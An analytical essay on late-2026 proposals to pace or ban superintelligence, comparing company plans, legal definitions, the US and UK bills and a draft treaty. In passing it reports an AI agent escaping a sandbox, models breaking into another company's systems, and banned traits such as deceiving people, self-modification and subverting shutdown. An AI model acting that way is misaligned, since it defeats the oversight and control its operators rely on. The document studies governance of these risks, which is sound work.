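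The employees wanted a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use it yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in the same spirit. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company's view that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it.

By September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that point had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. That autumn, Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, led by online video creators including Mark Rober and the channel Kurzgesagt, made a similar call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers propose tracking AI chips and creating a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they endorse the two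 conditions of the 2025 statement. But the text that people sign includes neither condition, so a signature shows support for slower development, not necessarily for a prohibition.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This reverses the burden of proof in the 2025 statement, since development continues until the company is convinced that it is unsafe.

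Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He also proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This amounts to a short pause on one use of each such model. An agency could extend the pause substantially.

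Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians of wide distributions from a model that the group recently had to revise, but they suggest that the waits are far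 too short if, as Lifland believes, safety needs many years of extra time.

Lifland would rather have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Unlike the prohibition in the 2025 statement, his pause could therefore end because diplomacy had failed, even if nobody had learned how to make superintelligence safe.

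Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes their rule that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

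This is a conditional prohibition repeated at each limit. No laboratory may cross the first limit until it has shown adequate safeguards, and the same then applies to the second. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an earlier version from Jakub Pachocki, in which each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki based the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

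Altman and Brockman's proposal comes closer than any other company proposal to the first condition of the 2025 statement. But they want to limit how far superintelligence goes, while the 2025 signatories want to prevent the first superintelligence. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

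Downes is a little harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company halted work on its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had escaped from a sandbox, at "a real competitive cost". A company that has stopped once might stop again, but without an agreed limit or an outside judge, each company would decide for itself when to do so.

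The table sets these proposals beside one another. "Burden of proof" means who has to make a case before the default changes.

| Proposal | Trigger | When it starts to bind | What ends it | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately | The passing of at least six months | People who want a longer pause |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | None | Never | Not applicable | Nobody |
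| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | When work could produce superintelligence | Nothing short of scientific consensus and public support together | People who want to build |
| Permanent ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | When the law takes effect | Repeal | People who want repeal, even if they can show safety |
| Aguirre's wording, September 2026 | Building general, autonomous systems near or beyond today's frontier | When a government adopts it | A demonstration of safety to an independent authority | Developers |
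| Team Human, autumn 2026 | The speed of AI development | When countries agree | Not specified | Not specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | A future need to slow automated AI development | Not yet: the tools come first | Not specified | In effect, people who want to slow down |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A much more capable model, or an unacceptable risk | Before the model helps to build others, or before training or release | 60 to 90 days for the wait, longer if an agency extends it | Companies assess the risk; government must justify a block |
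| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Reaching a capability limit | At the first limit, which they have not set | Adequate safeguards, until the next limit | Developers |

### Whether ordinary AI work could continue

In the press release for the 2025 statement, Hardin wrote that the signatories were calling for controllable tools that solve specific problems "rather than slowing down AI development". Russell similarly said that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense", and he has a point about the logic. Drug regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, and people don't usually call that a ban on medicine.

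Russell called the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures, but that covers only the first condition. A superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it. And a safety requirement that no developer can yet meet has the same effect as a ban until one can.

Much AI work would clearly be unaffected. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems for medicine or engineering. General-purpose frontier models are harder to classify, because training a better programming assistant is also a step towards superintelligence. Amodei makes a related point about recursive self-improvement. AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and there is a continuous range between these tasks and a model that builds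 its successor alone.

Mowshowitz reads the statement as covering only actions with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. In law, a proximate cause is one close enough to an outcome for a court to hold someone responsible for it. Making chips or publishing a paper would normally be too remote, but training a model that might itself be superintelligent would not. He adds that the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. One of those critics, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, although he does not expect even AGI soon.

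That reply to Krishnan is good, but only for people who share his forecast. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon must also expect the ban to affect frontier companies soon. How much ordinary work the ban would stop also depends on how lawmakers define superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid.

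### A worked example with four training runs

Mowshowitz does not put a number on "substantial chance", and the choice of number makes a large difference. Suppose developers plan four successive training runs, whose chances of producing superintelligence, if no earlier run has, are 1, 3, 10 and 30 per cent (invented figures). A regulator sets a tolerance and stops the first run whose chance exceeds it.

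| Run | Chance that this run crosses the line | Chance that this or an earlier run crosses it | Tolerances that stop development here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | Below 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 4.0% | From 1% to just under 3% |
| 3 | 10% | 13.6% | From 3% to just under 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 39.5% | From 10% to just under 30% |

The third column comes from multiplying each run's chance of staying below the line. The chance that all four stay below it is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.605, which leaves a chance of about 39.5 per cent that at least one crosses it. A regulator with a tolerance of 10 per cent per run would allow the first three, since none exceeds the limit on its own, and would accept a total risk of 13.6 per cent.

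Small steps make this worse. A hundred successive improvements, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of producing superintelligence, carry a combined risk of about 39 per cent, almost the same as the four runs together. A regulator who judged each step separately and accepted risks of up to 1 per cent would approve them all. A ban on actions with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence therefore also needs a limit on total risk, especially if AI research becomes a series of many small, automated improvements. In the four-run example, a regulator applying a total limit of 5 per cent would stop before the third run.

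The right tolerance also depends on how likely catastrophe would be once the line was crossed. If superintelligence had a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe, the third run would carry a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that catastrophe is nearly certain would put the risk close to 10 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable and still disagree about which run to stop. Each run in the example is also about three times as risky as the one before, so a regulator who underestimates the danger by a factor of three will typically stop one run too late.

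In practice, the ban becomes a pause when the next model that any frontier company wants to train exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, that happens at the second run. All frontier training would then stop with no end date, even though the forbidden run would have had a 97 per cent chance of producing a better but ordinary model. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, the companies could continue until the fourth run, but by then they would have taken a 13.6 per cent chance of building superintelligence.

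The AI Futures Project forecasts a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, which gives a rough idea of how close the real frontier is to that level. If ten frontier training runs in 2027 shared that risk equally, each would have about a 4 to 10 per cent chance of producing such an AI. A regulator that tolerated a 2 per cent risk per run would have to stop the first run, while one that tolerated 20 per cent would approve all ten.

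## Defining superintelligence precisely enough to ban it

A regulator has to define superintelligence before it can judge how likely a training run is to produce it. Some proposed definitions are based on how a system's performance compares with people's, others on how much harm it could do, and a few on both. At the end of 2026, no existing system meets the strictest definitions, while products already on sale arguably meet the loosest.

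### Definitions that compare AI with people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Greatly" requires a wide margin, "virtually all" requires breadth but allows a few gaps, and "cognitive" excludes physical skills such as running. "Of interest" doesn't specify whose interest, an omission that would matter more in a statute than in a book.

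The 2025 statement similarly describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The word "can" means that an ability counts even if nobody uses it. "All humans" means that the comparison is with the best person at each task, so the system has to beat the top mathematician at mathematics and the top negotiator at negotiating.

The phrase could also mean all of humanity working together. Max Tegmark defended the statement against Dean Ball in a debate on *Doom Debates*, a programme about the risks of AI. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the introduction described a system surpassing "the entire human species", and Tegmark at one point spoke of AI "smarter than all humans combined". That standard is much higher, because people working together can do things that no single person could,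 such as designing and building an airliner.

In its press release, the Future of Life Institute replaced "essentially all" with "most". If there were a hundred equally important tasks, a system would have to beat everyone at 51 to meet the looser wording and at perhaps 95 or more to meet the stricter one. Neither version lists the tasks, and the choice of tasks could decide whether a system qualifies. AI would look much more capable on a list with fifty branches of mathematics and one entry for running a difficult meeting than on a list with fifty kinds of meeting.

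The US bill to ban superintelligence began with a much lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". This is roughly a definition of AGI, since a system need not outperform humans and a broad range could be less than most domains or tasks. The definition also includes any system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. Another Senate bill, from September 2025, described superintelligence by autonomy, human-level cognition in most domains and the capacity to modify itself, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

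The text that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September appears to be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both use the verb "exceeds". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that similarly refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

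If the sponsors dropped "match", the permanent ban would no longer cover AI that equals capable people without surpassing them, although the bill's separate pause might. Even then, "most domains" would be a much lower threshold than "essentially all".

### Definitions that measure power to cause harm

Sanders and Casar would also ban systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", a test that doesn't depend on how AI compares with people. Their September summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example, and Stan reports that the introduced version also covers humanity's destruction. Meeting either test is enough, so a system with large gaps in its abilities would still be illegal if it met this one. "Plan and execute" seems to require that the system could carry out the plan itself. A model that only helped a terrorist design a virus, even a very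 deadly one, would probably not qualify.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition combines performance and power in one test. A system is superhuman enough if it could destroy humanity, so the drafters don't have to define "significantly" or "essentially all". The paper's introduction uses an ordinary comparison with people, which the drafters chose to leave out of the treaty.

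In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill written by ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that it is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. The definition in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It makes no comparison with human performance. The five verbs differ greatly in strength, since circumventing the police, as burglars do, is much easier than neutralising them.

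Sobel and ControlAI also proposed amending another bill, on cyber security, to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's definition of superintelligence: systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a system must be able to do all three to qualify. ControlAI thinks this could become the first definition of superintelligence in any law.

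These definitions directly address what people fear, but a system's power depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. If Britain greatly improved its cyber defences, a system that had counted as superintelligence might no longer qualify, even though nobody had changed it. A developer could also argue that a system in a sealed laboratory cannot damage anyone's security and is therefore legal to build. A definition that compared the system's abilities with people's would avoid that argument, because the system would be just as good at mathematics inside the laboratory as outside.

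### Applying the definitions to today's models

By December 2026 the strongest public models were superhuman at some things and roughly equal to experts at others. ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March, requires a system to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When it launched, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored below 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified both results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. With tools, it scored 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines on which the best model scored 8 per cent in early 2025.

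Forecasting is a closer case. On questions from May to August 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, so the AI systems did not significantly outperform all humans at forecasting. Falling short on one task would not settle whether current systems are superintelligent, but Genewein and colleagues also judge them not general enough.

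| Definition | What it measures | Level it requires | Does it catch the strongest models of December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Performance | Far above people in virtually all domains | No |
| 2025 statement | Performance | Well above all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| The statement's press release | Performance | Above all humans on most cognitive tasks | Probably not, but it depends on the list of tasks |
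| US bill, summary of 3 September 2026 | Performance or power | Equal to people across a broad range, or able to disempower humanity | Arguably yes |
| US bill as introduced | Performance or power | Above people in most domains, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Open to argument |
| Draft treaty | Both together | Superhuman enough to destroy humanity | No |
| UK bill | Power | Able to damage national security by defeating the authorities | Arguably yes, through hacking |
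| UK "kill switch" amendment | Power | Able to threaten security, oversight and international stability | Probably not |

The September summary is the most likely to cover existing models, because they already match people at programming, mathematics, translation, answering expert questions and forecasting, and a court could easily call that a broad range. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced his bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Greg Brockman suggested might be AGI. If Brockman was right, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban a product that went on sale the same day. Reason's criticism of the bill therefore has some merit when applied to the summary.

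The introduced text is harder to classify because, according to the reports, it refers to "human" performance rather than that of all humans. If "human" means a typical adult, current models may already exceed that standard in most domains that involve only text and images, but they probably do not if it means the leading expert in each domain.

Under the UK bill, the argument would be about hacking. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "critical", and its models have already broken into another company's systems. A prosecutor could argue that software able to break into well-protected networks unaided can subvert the police or an intelligence service and so damage national security. The defence would reply that breaking into a network does not amount to defeating the authority that owns it. The break-in is some evidence that a model can escape oversight, but the amendment also requires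 that the model could upend international stability, which nobody has shown.

In the debate, Ball worried that any legal definition of superintelligence would ban a system that might pose none of the dangers Tegmark feared. He imagined one that had solved the open problems of mathematics, was speeding up science and AI research, and was better than any person at programming and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030. AI has since solved some of those problems and sped up AI research, so his example now looks much less remote. But it also supports his opponents' case, because a system that speeds up AI research could help build a more dangerous successor.

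### Uneven abilities and attempts to score them

AI's abilities have improved unevenly. A model may be able to prove a new theorem but not remember what its user told it last week. Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others tried to measure this unevenness in a 2025 paper that defines AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, worth ten percentage points each. In the debate, Tegmark said GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and named long-term memory as a particular weakness.

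A score of this kind is much easier to check than a phrase like "broad range", but it would still be risky to put one in a law. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory would score 90 per cent, but so would a possibly very different system with nine-tenths of the marks for every ability. If the law banned anything above 95 per cent, a developer could stay legal by leaving one ability weak and letting customers add it later. The scale also ends at the level of an educated adult, so it can show whether a system has reached AGI but not how far it has gone beyond it.

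Another problem with using tests as legal limits is that models can master a test in less time than legislatures often take to pass a bill. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from below 1 per cent to a perfect score in about eight months.

### Hidden abilities and a line nobody can see in advance

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model, with only the setup around it changed. A regulator who tested it in the standard way would have underestimated it by almost 30 percentage points. New methods can also bring out abilities long after release. Ball used to doubt that making models larger would soon produce serious biological or hacking dangers. He changed his mind when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, because its results in mathematics, biology and hacking were far better.

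Sanders and Casar's phrase "can easily be modified" is meant to cover hidden abilities. It is a sensible addition, but what counts as easy depends on techniques that others may invent later. A model that was legal when a company released it could become illegal months later because someone published a free tool for modifying it.

Predicting a system's abilities before training is even harder. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably tell that until developers have trained them, and by then a dangerous system might already exist. Their draft treaty therefore requires countries not to allow activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and it sets numerical limits on training. Under its definitions, anyone who exceeds these limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence, so inspectors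 do not have to prove what an unfinished system would have become. This means a developer with a harmless purpose could also break the treaty, although authorities can approve exceptions, for example for medical AI.

Their definition of AI involves a similar trade-off. They concede that it may be too broad and might need narrowing to clearly exclude spellcheckers. But they think that if they banned only machine learning, researchers might turn to other methods to continue pursuing superintelligence legally.

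### Whether a ban can be defined by its outcome

A corporate lawyer with experience at technology companies has argued that campaigners too often define the systems they want banned by outcome, such as "systems that could cause extinction". A company's lawyers need to know before training starts whether the plan is legal. If the only test is whether the system could kill everyone, they will advise that it could not, and nobody can show otherwise until it is too late. The lawyer expects in-house counsel to look for a way around any wording and wants campaigners to have specific thresholds and forbidden capabilities ready when a legislator asks for them.

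People who disagreed argued that a slogan can be simple as long as someone drafts the detailed law later. They cited the American ban on assault weapons. Its supporters campaigned for it in a few words, but the law listed particular models, features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. The lawyer accepted the distinction between slogan and law but took the example as support for a precise definition, because the detailed list made the ban legally usable.

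Another critic drew the opposite lesson from the same law, that a precise rule can miss its purpose. Many of the features on the list concerned how a gun looked, so some hunting rifles stayed legal although they were more powerful than the banned guns. This critic would prefer something like the control of nuclear weapons. The leaders of the United States and China would publish a list of forbidden activities and make clear that any newly discovered route to superintelligence is also forbidden. The lawyer thought a ban would fail this way, because companies would exploit whatever the text left unclear.

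The lawyer is right that it would be unfair to imprison someone for crossing a line that nobody could have located. But laws against reckless conduct often refer to the danger a person creates without listing every way of creating it. They work because people know from experience that, for example, driving fast past a school is dangerous. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence, so a ban needs specific rules about conduct. It also needs to state the outcome it is meant to prevent, or regulators will have no basis for changing the rules when developers find a way around them. Scher and colleagues' draft includes both specific rules and a stated outcome.

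### Tegmark's two replies

Tegmark has answered the demand for a definition with a comparison to the campaign against child labour. In the debate with Ball he made the same point about child pornography. Lawmakers had to choose an age and describe the forbidden material, but they did so after the public had agreed on a ban. He said the 2025 statement was deliberately vague because it was meant to create the political will for experts to write the details.

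This is a good defence of the statement, but it doesn't help much with a bill. The first campaigners against child labour could see children working in factories. They might disagree about a fifteen-year-old, but a six-year-old in a coal mine was a clear case. Superintelligence has no clear cases yet. The disputed cases are the models that companies are training now, and a law that didn't settle them would fail to achieve most of its purpose.

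Tegmark also replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. It could list harms that society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require each company to persuade independent experts that its system will not cause them. He compared this with drug regulation. A rule against drugs that cause babies to be born without limbs would not stop a drug that damaged their kidneys, so regulators ask the maker to measure all the side effects.

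His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, which he wrongly said had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The US regulator never approved it for that use, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in other countries. The true history supports his argument better, because an official at the regulator kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence of safety without having to define the harm that eventually appeared.

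Ball replied that aviation regulators set standards for things that engineers can check, such as the material in a turbine blade, rather than asking for proof that an aircraft will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write such standards for a system that does almost everything. He also feared that an agency with such a wide remit would start rejecting useful AI because it threatened jobs. But he said he would gladly support specific tests if someone could devise them, and expected companies to run them even without a law.

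Safety standards remove the need to decide whether a system is superintelligent, which is an advantage because the definitions handle uneven abilities badly. Someone still has to decide which systems need approval. Tegmark suggested those that plausible experts think might cause harm, with stricter requirements for more dangerous classes, so the dispute would shift from defining superintelligence to classifying systems. His proposal would also change the policy, because it amounts to licensing, as Ball observed, and drops the condition of public support.

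### Perplexity as a yardstick

The capability limits that Jakub Pachocki proposed rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, testers give a model part of a text and record the probability it assigns to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Suppose the next three words are "the cat slept" and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability per word. Perplexity is 1 divided by this typical probability, or 4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

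Perplexity suits the series of limits that Altman and Brockman want because it is a single number that keeps falling as prediction improves, whereas a test such as ARC-AGI-3 stops being informative once models reach 100 per cent. Using perplexity also doesn't require agreement on a list of human tasks, but all the laboratories would have to measure it on the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others.

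On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with others on the idea, but he had serious objections. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. This can make the model far better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which would improve their models in ways the limit does not measure.

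He also considers the measure easy to game. For instance, the developer of the better model could halve the probability the model gives to each correct word, from 1/2 to 1/4, and spread the rest thinly over thousands of wrong words. Its perplexity would rise from 2 to 4, the same as the weaker model's, but it could still write exactly the same text because the correct word would remain its first choice each time.

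An inspector with full access to the model might catch that trick. The reinforcement learning problem is more serious because it would arise even if no one cheated. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do, and no particular perplexity value marks the point at which AI surpasses people. A fall in perplexity could still be a useful sign that a model needs closer testing, but a law banning superintelligence would need a different definition.

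## How two bills and a draft treaty would prohibit development

A law against superintelligence must specify what it forbids, and because nobody has built a superintelligence, most of the forbidden acts involve systems and research that might lead to one. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), and Alex Sobel presented ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the British Parliament. None of the three texts contains both conditions of the 2025 statement.

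An imagined company, Larkspur, illustrates how the two bills and the draft treaty would work. It has staff in California and London and an annual turnover of £20 billion, and it plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Its current model works as a research agent, choosing AI experiments and running them overnight, while a manager approves the overall research plan once a month. The current model is also good at breaking into computer networks.

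### The US bill's permanent ban and temporary pause

Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence itself and also any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these. As Reason describes the text, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, and using a system only inside the company counts as deployment. The accounts in Reason and Roll Call establish five of the traits:

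- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift", or substantial help, to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Senator Bernie Sanders's office named as banned when it announced the bill on 3 September.

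Stan reports from the sponsors' section-by-section summary that the pause, a separate measure, would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice that many, so every current frontier model is probably well above that threshold. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

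After that, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department on scientific and technical questions.

The pause is therefore a prohibition with an administrative condition. It would end when an office was ready to work, whether or not scientists agreed that anyone could build advanced AI safely. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, or the department could rush out weak rules and end it.

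The ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so only a new law could end it. This is the bill's biggest difference from the 2025 statement, and one of Marcus's main reasons for opposing the bill. The bill also covers more systems than the statement, because a system could have one of the six traits and still be far from superintelligent.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors introduced the bill almost three weeks after the summary came out and changed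 at least some of the wording in between.

Larkspur could not begin its planned training run, which is 50 times the threshold for the pause. Once the department had issued its rules, the company could apply for a charter, submit its plan and, if the department agreed, start training. It would need further approval before releasing the model.

The research agent would be a harder problem, because it has at least two of the six traits. A charter for the new model would not make it legal for Larkspur to keep the agent, even for internal use. If the agency still had the power, described in the September summary, to supervise the removal of capabilities, Larkspur might be able to remove the agent's hacking and research skills. Otherwise it would presumably have to delete the agent, since possessing it would be an offence. Larkspur would also have to train the new model without giving it any of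 the six traits, which would be difficult because a model that is better at programming is usually better at hacking too.

### The British bill's three kinds of precursor

ControlAI had written a version of the British bill by May 2026, and the text that Sobel presented in September may differ from it. ControlAI's version has 42 clauses. It puts the Home Secretary in charge and lets them delegate enforcement to another public body. It treats precursors differently depending on whether they are resources, skills or "accelerants".

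The only resource the draft names is computing capacity on AI chips, which the government would monitor but not limit, so a training run could not be illegal because of its size alone. The Home Secretary would designate important suppliers of this capacity, such as large data centres. Each would keep a register of its customers, the amount of computing they used and, as far as it knew, what they used it for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.

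The four skills that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence are hacking, persuading or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money and other financial resources, and developing weapons or similarly dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently". This includes cases in which a person takes part but has no meaningful control, such as when someone hands over money whenever the system asks for it.

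Developers would have to take precautions against any "material improvement" in these skills, meaning one that an expert in testing AI would consider a meaningful increase. They would filter their training data, avoid rewarding the relevant behaviour and watch for other abilities that might contribute to hacking or manipulation. The Home Secretary would set the detailed requirements and explain to Parliament how each one reduces a specific risk. The government would have to review that explanation at least every six months.

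The draft would criminalise automated AI research, the only accelerant it names. The offence covers research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or strongly influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

A company could therefore stay within the law by having someone approve every stage in advance. Under the clause on skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but the clause on automated research has no such exclusion. The research might be legal even if a manager approved two hundred experiments without reading the proposals. If ControlAI wants to stop recursive self-improvement, it should close this gap.

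A person would commit an offence by developing superintelligence, or helping to develop it, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Deliberately improving one of the four skills would count as helping. A developer could not argue in defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or followed a voluntary safety code. In deciding whether someone was reckless, the court would consider extra precautions, except those designed to manage the risks of superintelligence rather than prevent its development.

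The British draft takes nearly the opposite approach to the 2025 statement's first condition, under which good evidence that people could control a superintelligence is part of what would allow developers to build one. A developer with such evidence would still have no defence under the draft, although the judge could consider efforts to reduce the risk when choosing a sentence.

The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine if the offence continued. After a conviction, the court would have to order that relevant models, data, code and hardware be forfeited and normally destroyed. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. The penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions is less settled, because the clause that creates it refers to the wrong subsection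 and the Home Secretary would choose the amount.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's models without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could order a company to suspend an activity, and in an emergency could do so even if the company had broken no law. An emergency order would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament the reasons. The ban would also apply to the government.

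The draft contains no clause that lifts the ban, so only Parliament could end it. Unlike Sanders and Casar's proposal, it doesn't call the ban permanent, but the legal effect is the same. It gives no role to scientific consensus or public support. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold a meeting of ministers from different countries every six months.

Larkspur could in principle do its training run in Britain. If it rented a designated data centre, the operator would record the company's name, the computing it used and the stated purpose. Larkspur would have to filter hacking material out of its training data and follow the other precautions. Even so, a much larger general-purpose model would probably be better at hacking than the old one. If it were, the court would presume that Larkspur had taken a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence.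 The outcome would depend on whether the company had considered that risk properly and whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

Larkspur would have to change how it uses its research agent. The manager approves a plan once a month, but the agent chooses its own experiments in between, so it probably has material autonomy. The company could stop using the agent for research or have a person approve each important stage. If the company did neither and a court convicted it, the fine could reach £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each further day. Executives could go to prison, and the court could order the agent and the computers it ran on destroyed.

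Moving the computers to Norway might not exempt Larkspur from the British law. The offences cover work if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain, and Larkspur's London staff might be designing the experiments. The law would not apply if the company did everything in California.

### The draft treaty's limits on chips, training and research

Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. A treaty binds countries, so each member would pass its own laws to make companies comply. They rely much more on numerical limits than ControlAI does, because inspectors from rival countries can check numbers more easily than they can judge intentions.

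Under the draft treaty, members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training (further training after the main run) above 10²³ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could go ahead under monitoring, and smaller runs would not need monitoring. An international technical body would oversee the system and could revise the limits as methods improved.

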